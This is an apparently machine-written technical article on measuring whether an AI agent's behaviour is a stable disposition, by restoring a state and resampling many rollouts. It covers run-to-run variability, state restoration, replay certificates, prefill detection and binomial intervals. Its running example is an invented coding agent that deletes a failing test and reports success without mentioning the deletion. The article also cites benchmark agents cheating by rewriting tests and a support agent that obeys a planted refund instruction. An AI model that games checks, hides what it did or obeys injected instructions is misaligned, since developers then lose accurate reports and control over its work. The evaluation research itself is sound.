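# Repeated sampling from one state as a test of whether an AI agent's behaviour reflects a stable disposition

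## Why one run of an AI agent does not show how it usually behaves

Repeated sampling from one state estimates how often an AI agent would repeat something it did once. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reasons, calls a tool (a search, a shell command, an edit to a file), reads the result and continues until the task ends. Each pass through the loop involves some chance, so two runs that begin the same way can end differently. To find out whether an agent that took a shortcut usually does so, an evaluator returns it to the state it was in before the shortcut, runs it many times from there and counts how often it takes the shortcut again.

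### How a run comes about

A language model produces an action one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. A passage of reasoning and a command may take a few hundred draws. The tool then returns its result, which is also appended to the text, and sampling resumes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. A high temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one.

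Most of these draws are nearly certain, but a run contains very many of them. Suppose that at every token the model gives one candidate a probability of 99 per cent and another the remaining 1 per cent. Two runs then match on any single token with probability 0.99² + 0.01², about 98 per cent, but on all of the first hundred tokens with a probability of only about 14 per cent. Once they differ, the model is continuing two different texts, so every later probability can differ as well.

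Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how early runs of the same task diverge. They collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a bug in a real software project. For one of their three models, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th token at temperature 0. Runs can differ even at temperature 0 because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests slightly change the probabilities the model computes.

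In one pair of temperature-0 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues describe, on a task from the web framework Django, the agent's reasoning matched for 93 tokens. One run then continued with a phrase about searching for a class, and the other with a phrase about checking the source code. The first run searched a single file, and later put its new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the small difference in wording. They may be right, but two runs are not enough to establish this, because each run had many later points at which it could also have gone differently.

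The effect is large over a whole benchmark. One agent in the same study solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5 per cent in all five. Five attempts would therefore include both a success and a failure on more than a third of the tasks. An overall score can completely obscure this variation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that, for agents that operate websites, two runs can have nearly the same success rate but differ on many of the individual tasks.

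Some agents vary much less. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) compares three models over three runs each on a set of database tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93 per cent of the tasks, compared with 78 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. But three runs can miss some variation. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten has a 73 per cent chance of solving it three times in a row, so some of the tasks with three matching outcomes would probably have a different outcome if the agent ran them more times.

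Not every difference between runs matters. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the order in which the agents called their tools and 0.69 for the inputs they gave those tools. The closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Variation in the inputs had no significant connection with failure, but variation in the choice of tools did. Two runs can therefore differ in nearly every sentence and still be the same in every respect the evaluator cares about, so the evaluator has to specify which behaviour to measure before counting how often it occurs.

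### Notation

The notation from here on follows *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), with one extension. The agent is in state sₖ just before its k-th action. *Causal Agent Replay* defines the state as everything the agent bases its decision on: its instructions, tool descriptions and the full message history. Here the state also includes the condition of the environment at that moment, such as the files on disk, whether or not the agent has looked at them.

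The policy, written π(·|s), is the probability distribution over the agent's next action in state s. It depends on s only through what the agent can read. The agent draws an action aₖ from π(·|sₖ), the environment answers with an observation oₖ, and together they produce the next state sₖ₊₁. A rollout is one run of the agent from a given state to the end, and the state from which an evaluator launches it is the start state. From a start state s₁, a particular rollout has the probability

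π(a₁|s₁) · P(o₁|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(o₂|s₂, a₂) · …

and so on to the last step. Let B stand for the behaviour of interest. A judge, which may be a rule, a person or another model, decides for each rollout whether it shows B. The recurrence rate is the probability that a rollout from s shows B:

p(s) = P(B|s).

The probability p(s) is the sum of the probabilities of all rollouts from s that show B. There are far too many rollouts to add up, so evaluators estimate p(s) by sampling some and calculating the fraction that show B. A single rollout that shows B rules out only p(s) = 0. It could have come from an agent that shows B once in a thousand rollouts or from one that shows B every time.

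Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue the same in *Thought Branches* about the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One chain of reasoning is one sample from the many the model could have produced, and they argue that studying it alone is inadequate for finding out what influenced the answer. They instead cut the reasoning off at a chosen sentence and generate the rest again, a hundred times per sentence in their main experiments.

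### What the rate belongs to, and what a transcript records

p(s) is a property of the whole system that produces the behaviour, not just the model. The system also includes the model's instructions, the software around it, its tools and its sampling settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an evaluation of an agent always tests the model and the surrounding software (the "harness") together.

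An agent's success rate can depend on its harness and sampling temperature. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the tasks in one harness and 34.9 per cent in another, at the same temperature. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 per cent at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0, in the same harness.

Instructions can matter even more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. An agent could then pass only by cheating, for instance by rewriting the tests or making the program recognise them. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under loose instructions, but in only 1 per cent when told to stop and explain if a test was flawed. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell only from above 85 per cent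 to 33 per cent. All the instructions, even the loosest, told the agent not to modify the tests. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are out of date, and each is an average over many tasks, not a recurrence rate from one state. But GPT-5's rate changed so much with the instructions that it is hard to speak of a single rate of cheating for the model.

Tool access belongs on the list for the same reason. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, cheating fell most for models that had mainly cheated by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

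A transcript records the instructions, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and the tool results from one run. It normally omits the tokens the software could have drawn but didn't, so it doesn't show the probabilities behind the run. Its information about the environment is also limited to what the agent's tools reported. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but whether a reservation exists depends on the airline's database.

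### A deleted test

The example used throughout is invented and simpler than most real cases. A developer gives a coding agent access to a software project and tells it to make the project's suite of 41 tests pass. The agent then takes the following actions.

1. It runs the suite: 40 tests pass and one fails.
2. It opens the failing test and the function that the test checks.
3. It edits the function.
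4. It runs the suite again, and the same test fails.
5. It edits the function a second time.
6. It runs the suite again, and the same test still fails.
7. It writes in its reasoning that the test "seems outdated" and deletes it.
8. It runs the suite, and all 40 remaining tests pass.
9. It reports to the developer that the test suite now passes, and does not mention the deletion.

In this example, B means that the agent deletes the failing test and then reports success without disclosing the deletion. A rollout in which it deletes the test and tells the developer does not count. The judge could be a short program that compares the test files before and after the run, and a person who reads the final message.

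Real agents do this kind of thing. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer who complained that a coding assistant facing failing tests "just casually deleted my test file". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) and *FrogNano* (2026) both include tampering with tests in their catalogues of coding agents' shortcuts.

The developer who discovers the deletion may want to know several things, and they are easy to run together.

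The probability that a behaviour would happen again, p(s), depends on the state s from which the agent continues. Many rollouts might end with a proper repair from s₁, before the agent has done anything, but fewer might do so from s₇, after two failed attempts. Estimating p(s) requires many rollouts from a start state that the evaluator can restore, and the estimate has a margin of error.

The transcript of a single run does not show why the agent deleted the test. The instruction mentioned only making the suite pass, two repairs had failed, the agent had permission to delete files, and its reasoning called the test outdated. Any of these could have contributed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to the common practice of naming the cause of a failure from a finished transcript, because this cannot distinguish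 a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. Even the step at which things went wrong can be hard to find. In an example from Shah, a support agent reads a customer's message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund, and pays it. The payment is the visible harm, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Running the agent again from an unchanged state does not by itself identify which feature of that state was responsible. That requires changing the feature and seeing whether the outcome changes.

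One run in which an agent deleted a test does not show that it generally deletes tests it cannot fix. That would be a stable disposition, a tendency that recurs on repetition and persists over a stated range of situations. Even if the agent deleted the test in 95 per cent of runs from s₇, this would not be enough to establish such a disposition, because those runs all involve the same project, failing test and wording of the instruction. The results of *ImpossibleBench* show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the wording alone.

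The answers matter because they call for different repairs. If p(s₁) is 2 per cent, the developer can install a check that detects missing tests, discards the run and starts again, and the second attempt will nearly always be free of the problem. If p(s₁) is 90 per cent, the same check mostly wastes money, because three fresh attempts in a row would all show B with a probability of 73 per cent. The developer cannot tell which case applies from an average score over many tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such a score cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. A low rate does not guarantee safety, since at 10,000 runs a day, 2 per cent comes to 200 deleted tests.

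Where to make a lasting repair depends on what causes the behaviour and how widely it persists. If the deletions stop once the instruction says that a failing test may stay failing, the developer can fix the problem quickly by changing the instruction. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose that behaviour that shifts with the agent's role, objectives or rules probably originates there, and adjusting them can work. Behaviour that persists through such changes points to the model itself, where rules about outputs give weaker protection. The paper does not test this framework, and the two sources can interact. Under this framework, if the agent kept deleting the test under every reasonable wording, the developer should restrict its access to the test files or change the model rather than keep editing the prompt.

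## What has to be restored for two runs to start from the same state

To estimate p(s₇) for the agent that deleted a test, the developer has to return the agent to the point just after its second failed repair before each rollout. The transcript is not enough for this because it holds only the messages. The state of the project's files, the running programs and the random number generators at that point can also affect what the agent does next.

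### The parts of a state

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide the state at a given step into the history the agent can read, the environment, and the process state. Process state means whatever the running programs hold in memory, such as open files and the position of a random number stream.

The evaluator has to restore the history as the model received it. At s₇ it includes two edits, three reports of a failing test, and the agent's earlier reasoning if the model could still read it at step 7. Some commercial interfaces return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, and some remove old reasoning from the text that the model reads at the next turn. An evaluator who rebuilds the history from a log may therefore omit text that the model had or include text that it no longer had. Suppose that at step 5 the agent had worked out that the test contradicts the project's documentation. If the restored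 history lacked that reasoning, the agent would have to work it out again, and in some rollouts it would not.

The environment includes files, databases and any services the agent can reach. Evaluators usually restore it by loading a saved copy (a snapshot) or by starting from scratch and rerunning the recorded actions. Both methods can fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried the snapshot method on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, by copying the saved database files back into place. The running program kept using the version it had cached in memory, and no error appeared. They noticed only because they had computed a hash, a short code that changes when the data change, for the state before and after. Once they cleared the cache, all 25 restored copies matched.

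Re-executing the recorded actions avoids stale copies, but it assumes that every action has the same result the second time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss an earlier study by Min and colleagues that rebuilt 590 AppWorld states this way and checked each one with a hash of the task and the recorded commands. The hash confirms that the evaluator ran the same commands for the same task, but it would match even if one of the commands had produced a different result. Nobody has measured whether the 590 states were the same.

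Real services are even harder to restore, since an evaluator cannot unsend an email or always reverse a payment. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses mock tools. This makes restoration possible, but the measured rate applies to a system with those mock tools. The evaluator also cannot rely on playing back recorded tool results, because these fit only as long as the agent makes the same calls. In a small trial by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the recorded path.

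### Exact replay and distributional replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish three claims an evaluator might make about a restored state. The first is that the environment and the process state match the original. The second is exact replay, in which the continuation reproduces the recorded one step for step because the evaluator has also restored the randomness. The third is distributional replay, in which each continuation uses fresh randomness but follows the same probabilities as the original run.

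Distributional replay is enough to estimate a recurrence rate. Any procedure that draws rollouts with the right probabilities will estimate p(s) correctly, whether or not a rollout repeats the recorded run. Restoring the state is the usual way to get those probabilities right. Strictly, only the probability of the measured behaviour has to be right, so small imperfections in the restored state may be harmless. For example, if the restored files carry new timestamps but these don't change how often the agent deletes the test, p(s₇) is unaffected.

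If a replay also reproduced the model's own random draws, a hundred rollouts would be a hundred copies of one run, and the measured rate would be either 0 or 100 per cent, whatever the true rate. Exact replay is still useful for debugging, for checking that a restoration worked, and for some comparisons between a run and an edited version of it.

### Identical snapshots that continued differently

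Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a snapshot that looks perfect continues like the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose simulated tools can fail at random, and set the failure rate to 5 or 20 per cent. They chose 24 states across six subject areas, taken from shorter and longer tasks at one third and two thirds of the way through. From each state, a fixed program that already had the correct answers, rather than a language model, carried out the rest of the task, retrying a failed call up to ten times per item. Any difference between continuations therefore came from the environment.

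A program that needs random numbers normally computes them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. AgentCE-Bench draws its tool failures from one such sequence, but the snapshots did not record the run's position in it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each snapshot five times without setting a seed, the five copies always had identical hashes, but they differed in 17 of the 24 states at the 5 per cent failure rate and in 22 at the 20 per cent rate.

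They then repeated the experiment with one fixed seed for each state. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot, same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with one another, same seed | 0 | 0 |
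| Live run and a restored snapshot with its random stream position | 0 | 0 |

The restored copies matched one another but not the live run. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of its random number sequence, but every copy restarted the sequence. Replaying the recorded actions rebuilt the state correctly because it used up the same random numbers. Saving the position in the sequence with the snapshot, and restoring it before each continuation, removed every difference.

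The final grade was the same in all of these comparisons. The fixed program kept retrying until its calls succeeded, so the order of the failures did not affect the grade. An evaluator who compared only grades would have concluded that the snapshots were faultless. That conclusion would have been good enough for measuring this program's rate of task failure. A language model might respond to a failed call differently, for example by giving up on the tool, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the differences would then matter.

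Suppose the failing test in the deleted-test example uses a random input and fails three times in four. In some rollouts from s₇, the agent will run the suite once more before deciding whether to delete the test. If each rollout has a different seed, the test will pass in about a quarter of those reruns, leaving the agent no reason to delete it. But if every rollout starts with the same seed, the test will give the same result on that rerun in all of them, so a hundred rollouts will sample the model a hundred times and the test only once.

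Restoring the original position in the random sequence has the same drawback. Every rollout would get the same random draws from the environment as the recorded run, so the evaluator would be estimating the probability of B given those draws, which can differ from p(s₇). To estimate a recurrence rate, the evaluator should instead give the environment a new, independent seed in each rollout. Perfect agreement among rollouts in an environment that should vary suggests that they are sharing random draws.

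### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that evaluators publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when the same fixed policy continues both. The reference has to come from outside the restored copies, either from the live run or from a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions. With their seeded copies, for example, a comparison among the copies alone would have passed in all 24 states.

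The evidence needed to show that a state was restored depends on whether the evaluator claims exact or distributional replay. For exact replay, restored and reference runs must match at every step when they use the same random draws. For distributional replay, the evaluator chooses in advance a measure, such as the frequency of B, and how much the restored and reference runs may differ on it. Estimating a frequency takes more than one run, so both sides need repeated runs. For s₇, the developer could run one set of rollouts from the snapshot and another from states rebuilt by re-executing the first six actions, then compare how often the test disappears.

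The certificate should also include evidence that the comparison can detect a bad restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 deliberate changes to their snapshots, each to a single field, and the hash check caught all of them. With the random tool failures switched off, the same check had passed all 144 times. The check still missed the random stream, because a hash of the snapshot cannot reveal something the snapshot leaves out.

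The case for the certificate is strong, but the evidence behind it is narrow. All 24 states came from one benchmark, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored them with software they wrote. They picked the states to cover a grid of conditions, so the counts of 9 and 20 out of 24 can't be used to estimate how often snapshots fail elsewhere. They have not yet produced a certificate for distributional replay with a language model, which is the kind needed to measure a recurrence rate. No measured certificate of either kind was reported for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

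### Why hosted models vary even at temperature 0

Replaying an agent exactly also requires the model to produce the same tokens again. On a provider's servers it usually doesn't, even at temperature 0, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

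The same input can produce different outputs mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a post that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes with demand, and with it the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. This happens on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but according to the post, the computation behind a token rarely depends on which processor finishes first.

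Morph (2026), a vendor of code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, and complete agreement with software that computes each request the same way whatever the batch size. In a newer but small test at temperature 1.0, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent three requests to a hosted model again, byte for byte and with the same seed, and none of the four comparable replies came back the same. On servers they controlled, all 34 did. They could not rule out that the hosted service had discarded the seed.

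Shah treats the model's output as an input that the evaluator must record, and reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one instead of assuming that it will. Shah also observes that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

Most of this variation is harmless when measuring a recurrence rate. At ordinary temperatures it adds a little to the randomness of the draws, and users of the real system face it too. A change to the system during the measurement, such as a model update, is more serious because the rollouts before and after it sample different systems, and their average describes neither. At temperature 0, nearly all the model's variation comes from the server, so a hundred rollouts sent in an hour of low traffic may vary less than a hundred spread over a week.

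### Simulated users

Many agents talk to a user as they work. Recorded replies cannot stand in for the user in new rollouts, because the agent may say something it did not say in the original run. In the deleted-test example, the agent might ask for permission to delete the test in some rollouts from s₇, and the transcript contains no reply to that request. Evaluators therefore often have a second language model play the user. This model's state must also be restored, and its replies add further randomness.

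*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) measures how much such replies vary. Its benchmark tests whether agents can infer requirements that the user has not stated. GPT-5.6-Terra plays the user, given a persona, a partial understanding of the task, the conversation so far, and the agent's latest question or a visible consequence of its work. Liu and colleagues restored the exact context of 30 recorded user messages, generated each message five more times, and checked all 150 new messages by hand. In 96 per cent, the simulated user passed on exactly the information the situation allowed and nothing it had not observed. In 28 of the 30 contexts, it described the same incident and pressed for the same change all five times, in different words.

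This is good stability, but only for single messages. If each reply independently had a 4 per cent chance of going wrong, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one bad reply about a third of the time. The agent may also behave differently when the same content is worded differently, since the wording of instructions strongly affected cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation three times for two agents, and the average scores had a standard deviation of at most 4.3 points out of 100 between repetitions. This supports their comparisons between conditions but is weaker evidence about any one state, where an unusual reply could change the outcome while barely affecting the overall average.

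The evaluator measures a rate for the whole system, which includes the simulated user. If the evaluator wants to know how often the agent deletes the test when dealing with developers of this kind, the simulated user's replies should vary from rollout to rollout. Messages from before the start state are part of the history, so the evaluator should restore them word for word.

### A history the model did not write

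Sometimes the restored history is not the agent's own. A developer might give a newer model an older model's transcript to see what the newer one would do at s₇. An evaluator might write a history of misconduct by hand, because the model seldom reaches such a state unaided. Placing text on the model's side of the conversation like this is called prefilling. If the model can tell that it did not write the text, it may behave differently than if it had.

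Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether indie games or blockbuster games are better. They put each question to a model in seven phrasings and kept only those on which it always chose the same option. Eight models had enough stable preferences to include, with 346 to 673 questions each. Wang and colleagues then inserted text arguing for or against the model's preference at the start of its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model's final choice departed from the inserted position (resistance). To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text.

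Claude Opus 4.5 detected text that opposed its preference in 34 per cent of cases when the text was in the reasoning, 35 per cent when it opened the answer, and 9 per cent when it was an earlier reply. The model raised no false alarms about its own text, and it resisted inserted reasoning in 48.6 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89 per cent in the reasoning and 66 per cent at the start of the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing.

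Detection and resistance had largely separate causes. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5, sixfold for Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. The rewording had essentially no effect on resistance. Text that argued against the model's preference raised the odds of resistance in all eight models, by a factor of between 6.5 and 32, even in those that almost never detected anything.

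Inserting the text also left traces. Closed models do not accept inserted text in their hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put it in the visible reply, between tags that marked it as thinking. Opus 4.5 rarely produces such tags when answering casual questions. When it detected inserted reasoning and explained how it could tell, it cited an unusual structure 97 per cent of the time, mostly the tag. Its detection rate for reasoning therefore partly reflects a faulty restoration of the state.

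Results on agent transcripts were less consistent. Six models read transcripts of coding tasks from SWE-bench, some their own and some from other models, and were asked whether they had written each one. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the models' own transcripts and on those from other models, rounded to whole per cent. Guessing scores 50. The four rows are different ways of asking the question.

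| Question | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80 | 54 | 71 | 41 | 52 | 57 |
| Insertion not mentioned | 54 | 53 | 77 | 42 | 51 | 55 |
| Reasoning first | 52 | 78 | 81 | 55 | 49 | 49 |
| Insertion explained in detail | 77 | 86 | 67 | 58 | 48 | 46 |

A model whose score moves from 54 to 86 per cent with the wording of the question does not have a stable ability to recognise its own work. Some of the successes also depended on other cues. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful transcripts, along with those from other models. In another case, the evaluation software, Inspect, added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them from a log. The log viewer did not show the tags, but the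 model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. On a set of chat logs, they shifted its attribution rate by 24 percentage points. Even when the history is the model's own, evaluators can catch this kind of fault by comparing the raw request sent to the model with the original one.

These findings make rates from foreign histories hard to interpret. Suppose a model treats the history as foreign in 35 per cent of rollouts from s₇. It deletes the test in 10 per cent of those rollouts and in 60 per cent of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 60, or 42.5 per cent, although the model would delete the test 60 per cent of the time if it always treated the history as its own. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model that treated the scenario as a possible evaluation went along with it and deleted the test more often.

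No one yet has the data to make this correction. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, and Opus 4.5 denied having written them in 88 per cent of cases when asked. There were no genuine transcripts of the same kind, so we don't know how often it would deny misconduct it had committed. Asking may also create some of the suspicion it is meant to measure. When 14 models simply continued conversations in which someone had replaced a reply, fewer than 1 per cent of their continuations mentioned tampering. But the inserted text may still affect a model that doesn't mention it. In about 40 per cent of the continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted in the preference experiment, it returned to its usual choice without comment.

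It is safest to use a history that the model under test produced itself. Where none exists, the inserted text can imitate the model's style. When Wang and colleagues had each model write the insertions after seeing five of its own normal answers, detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0. Resistance also fell, but by less. A model that still resists may be returning to its usual behaviour without recognising anything foreign. If it would do so from that state anyway, the recurrence rate should include it. Wang and colleagues note that this is difficult to distinguish from genuine recognition without access to the model's internals.

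## Estimating how often the behaviour recurs

Suppose the developer in the deleted-test example wants to know how often the agent deletes the test and hides the deletion when it starts the task afresh, from state s₁. The developer runs 100 rollouts from s₁ and finds B in 12. The natural estimate is 12 per cent, but another 100 rollouts would probably give a different count, and the judge may have misclassified some of the rollouts.

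### The procedure

1. Fix the start state and every part of the system, including the sampling settings that real users get.
2. Define B, and write down how the judge should decide borderline cases, before reading any rollouts.
3. Choose the number of rollouts, n.
4. Run all n, each with fresh randomness in the model and the environment.
5. Judge every rollout by the same rule.
6. Report n, the number of rollouts that showed B (written k), and an interval for p(s).

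In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new temperature. If the deletion depended on a single token with a probability of 12 per cent, the software would never choose that token at temperature 0, and the measured rate would be 0. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, temperature 0 raises the average score from 67 to 75 per cent and increases the variance between questions about fivefold.

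Defining B in advance prevents the developer from choosing the definition that gives the rate they prefer. If 12 of 100 rollouts delete the test and another 6 keep it but mark it to be skipped, the rate is 12 or 18 per cent, depending on whether skipping counts as B.

The developer should also choose n in advance. Someone who runs rollouts in sets of 20 and stops at the first set without a deletion will eventually have one to report. If the true deletion rate is 12 per cent, each set has about an 8 per cent chance of containing no deletions, and the chance that at least one of ten sets has none is 55 per cent.

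Missing verdicts can also distort the count. If the judge crashes on 10 of the 100 rollouts and finds B in 12 of the other 90, the true count could be anywhere from 12 to 22. For their experiments on fine-tuned models, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*) set up their grading software to withhold the overall rate if any call to the judge fails, so that a missing verdict is not counted as a harmless run.

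The count excludes the run that prompted the test. The developer chose this state because B occurred in that run, so including it would add a guaranteed occurrence. That would change 12 in 100 only to 13 in 101, but it would change 0 in 20 to 1 in 21, or nearly 5 per cent.

### From a count to an interval

If the rollouts are independent and each shows B with probability p, then the probability of exactly k occurrences in n rollouts is

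P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k rollouts show B. To find the p that makes the observed count most probable, take the logarithm, differentiate and set the result to zero. This gives k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), and so the estimate is p̂ = k/n.

Over many repetitions of the whole test, p̂ averages p and has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n, p̂ falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95 per cent of the time. The simplest interval replaces the unknown p in this formula with p̂, as Miller does for large evaluations. For 12 occurrences in 100 samples, the interval is 5.6 to 18.4 per cent. This method is unreliable when the count is very small. If the behaviour never occurs in the sample, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval contains only 0.

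The Wilson interval avoids this by keeping the unknown p in the standard deviation. It contains every value of p for which the observed p̂ would be no more than z standard deviations away, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n.

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p̂ = 0.12 and n = 100, the centre is 0.134 and the half-width 0.064, so the interval runs from 7.0 to 19.8 per cent. The developer can report 12 deletions in 100 rollouts from s₁, a rate of 12 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 20 per cent. The 95 per cent means that if many developers each ran such a test, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

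A precise estimate requires many rollouts because the interval around the estimated rate narrows only with the square root of the number of rollouts. At a rate near 12 per cent, an interval of 3 percentage points either side requires about 450 rollouts, and one of 1 point either side requires about 4,000.

The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, which is poor when B is very rare or nearly universal. For one occurrence in 100, the interval starts at 0.18 per cent. If the true rate were 0.17 per cent, the interval would miss it in every test with at least one occurrence, which is 16 per cent of tests instead of the intended 5. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more occurrences would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. It contains the true rate at least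 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is, but is somewhat wider. For 12 in 100 it runs from 6.4 to 20.0 per cent, so the choice hardly matters there. The Clopper–Pearson interval is preferable when k is close to 0 or n, or when someone will rely on a limit as a guarantee.

### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose instead that the developer had run only 20 rollouts and seen no deletions. If the true deletion rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 13.9 per cent, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 14 per cent. The bound is one-sided because seeing no deletions can't rule out any rate as too low. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound; the one-sided Wilson bound, 11.9 per cent, is too low here. At the 12 per cent rate estimated from the longer test, 20 rollouts would show no deletions about 8 per cent of the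 time.

The same calculation gives the number of rollouts, n, that the developer needs. If none of them shows the behaviour, the developer can exclude a rate of p₀ when (1 − p₀)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For small p₀, this takes about 3/p₀ rollouts, so 300 rollouts without the behaviour put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate.

| Rate to exclude | Rollouts needed if none shows B | Rollouts needed if at most one shows B |
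|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last column is useful because an agent whose true rate is well below the limit can still, by chance, fail the test that allows no occurrences. An agent with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit in the third row, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 rollouts with no occurrences, but a 92 per cent chance of completing 473 with at most one. The developer has to choose between the two tests before starting, because allowing one occurrence only after seeing one would weaken the bound.

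Very small samples can miss much of the behaviour that larger ones reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse. They took one answer per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully on the single attempt, and 74 per cent at least once in the 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

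Counting requests with at least one harmful answer makes the result very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63 per cent of the requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made far fewer mistakes than this on Olmo's answers, so false alarms probably don't account for most of Llama's 74 per cent. But the two models may refuse in different ways, and the judge may be worse at recognising one kind of refusal.

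### Mistakes by the judge

With hundreds of rollouts, evaluators usually have another language model read the final messages and decide whether the agent disclosed the deletion. Let t be the judge's sensitivity, the proportion of rollouts with B that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the proportion of rollouts without B that it flags anyway. The rate at which it flags rollouts is then

q = t · p + f · (1 − p).

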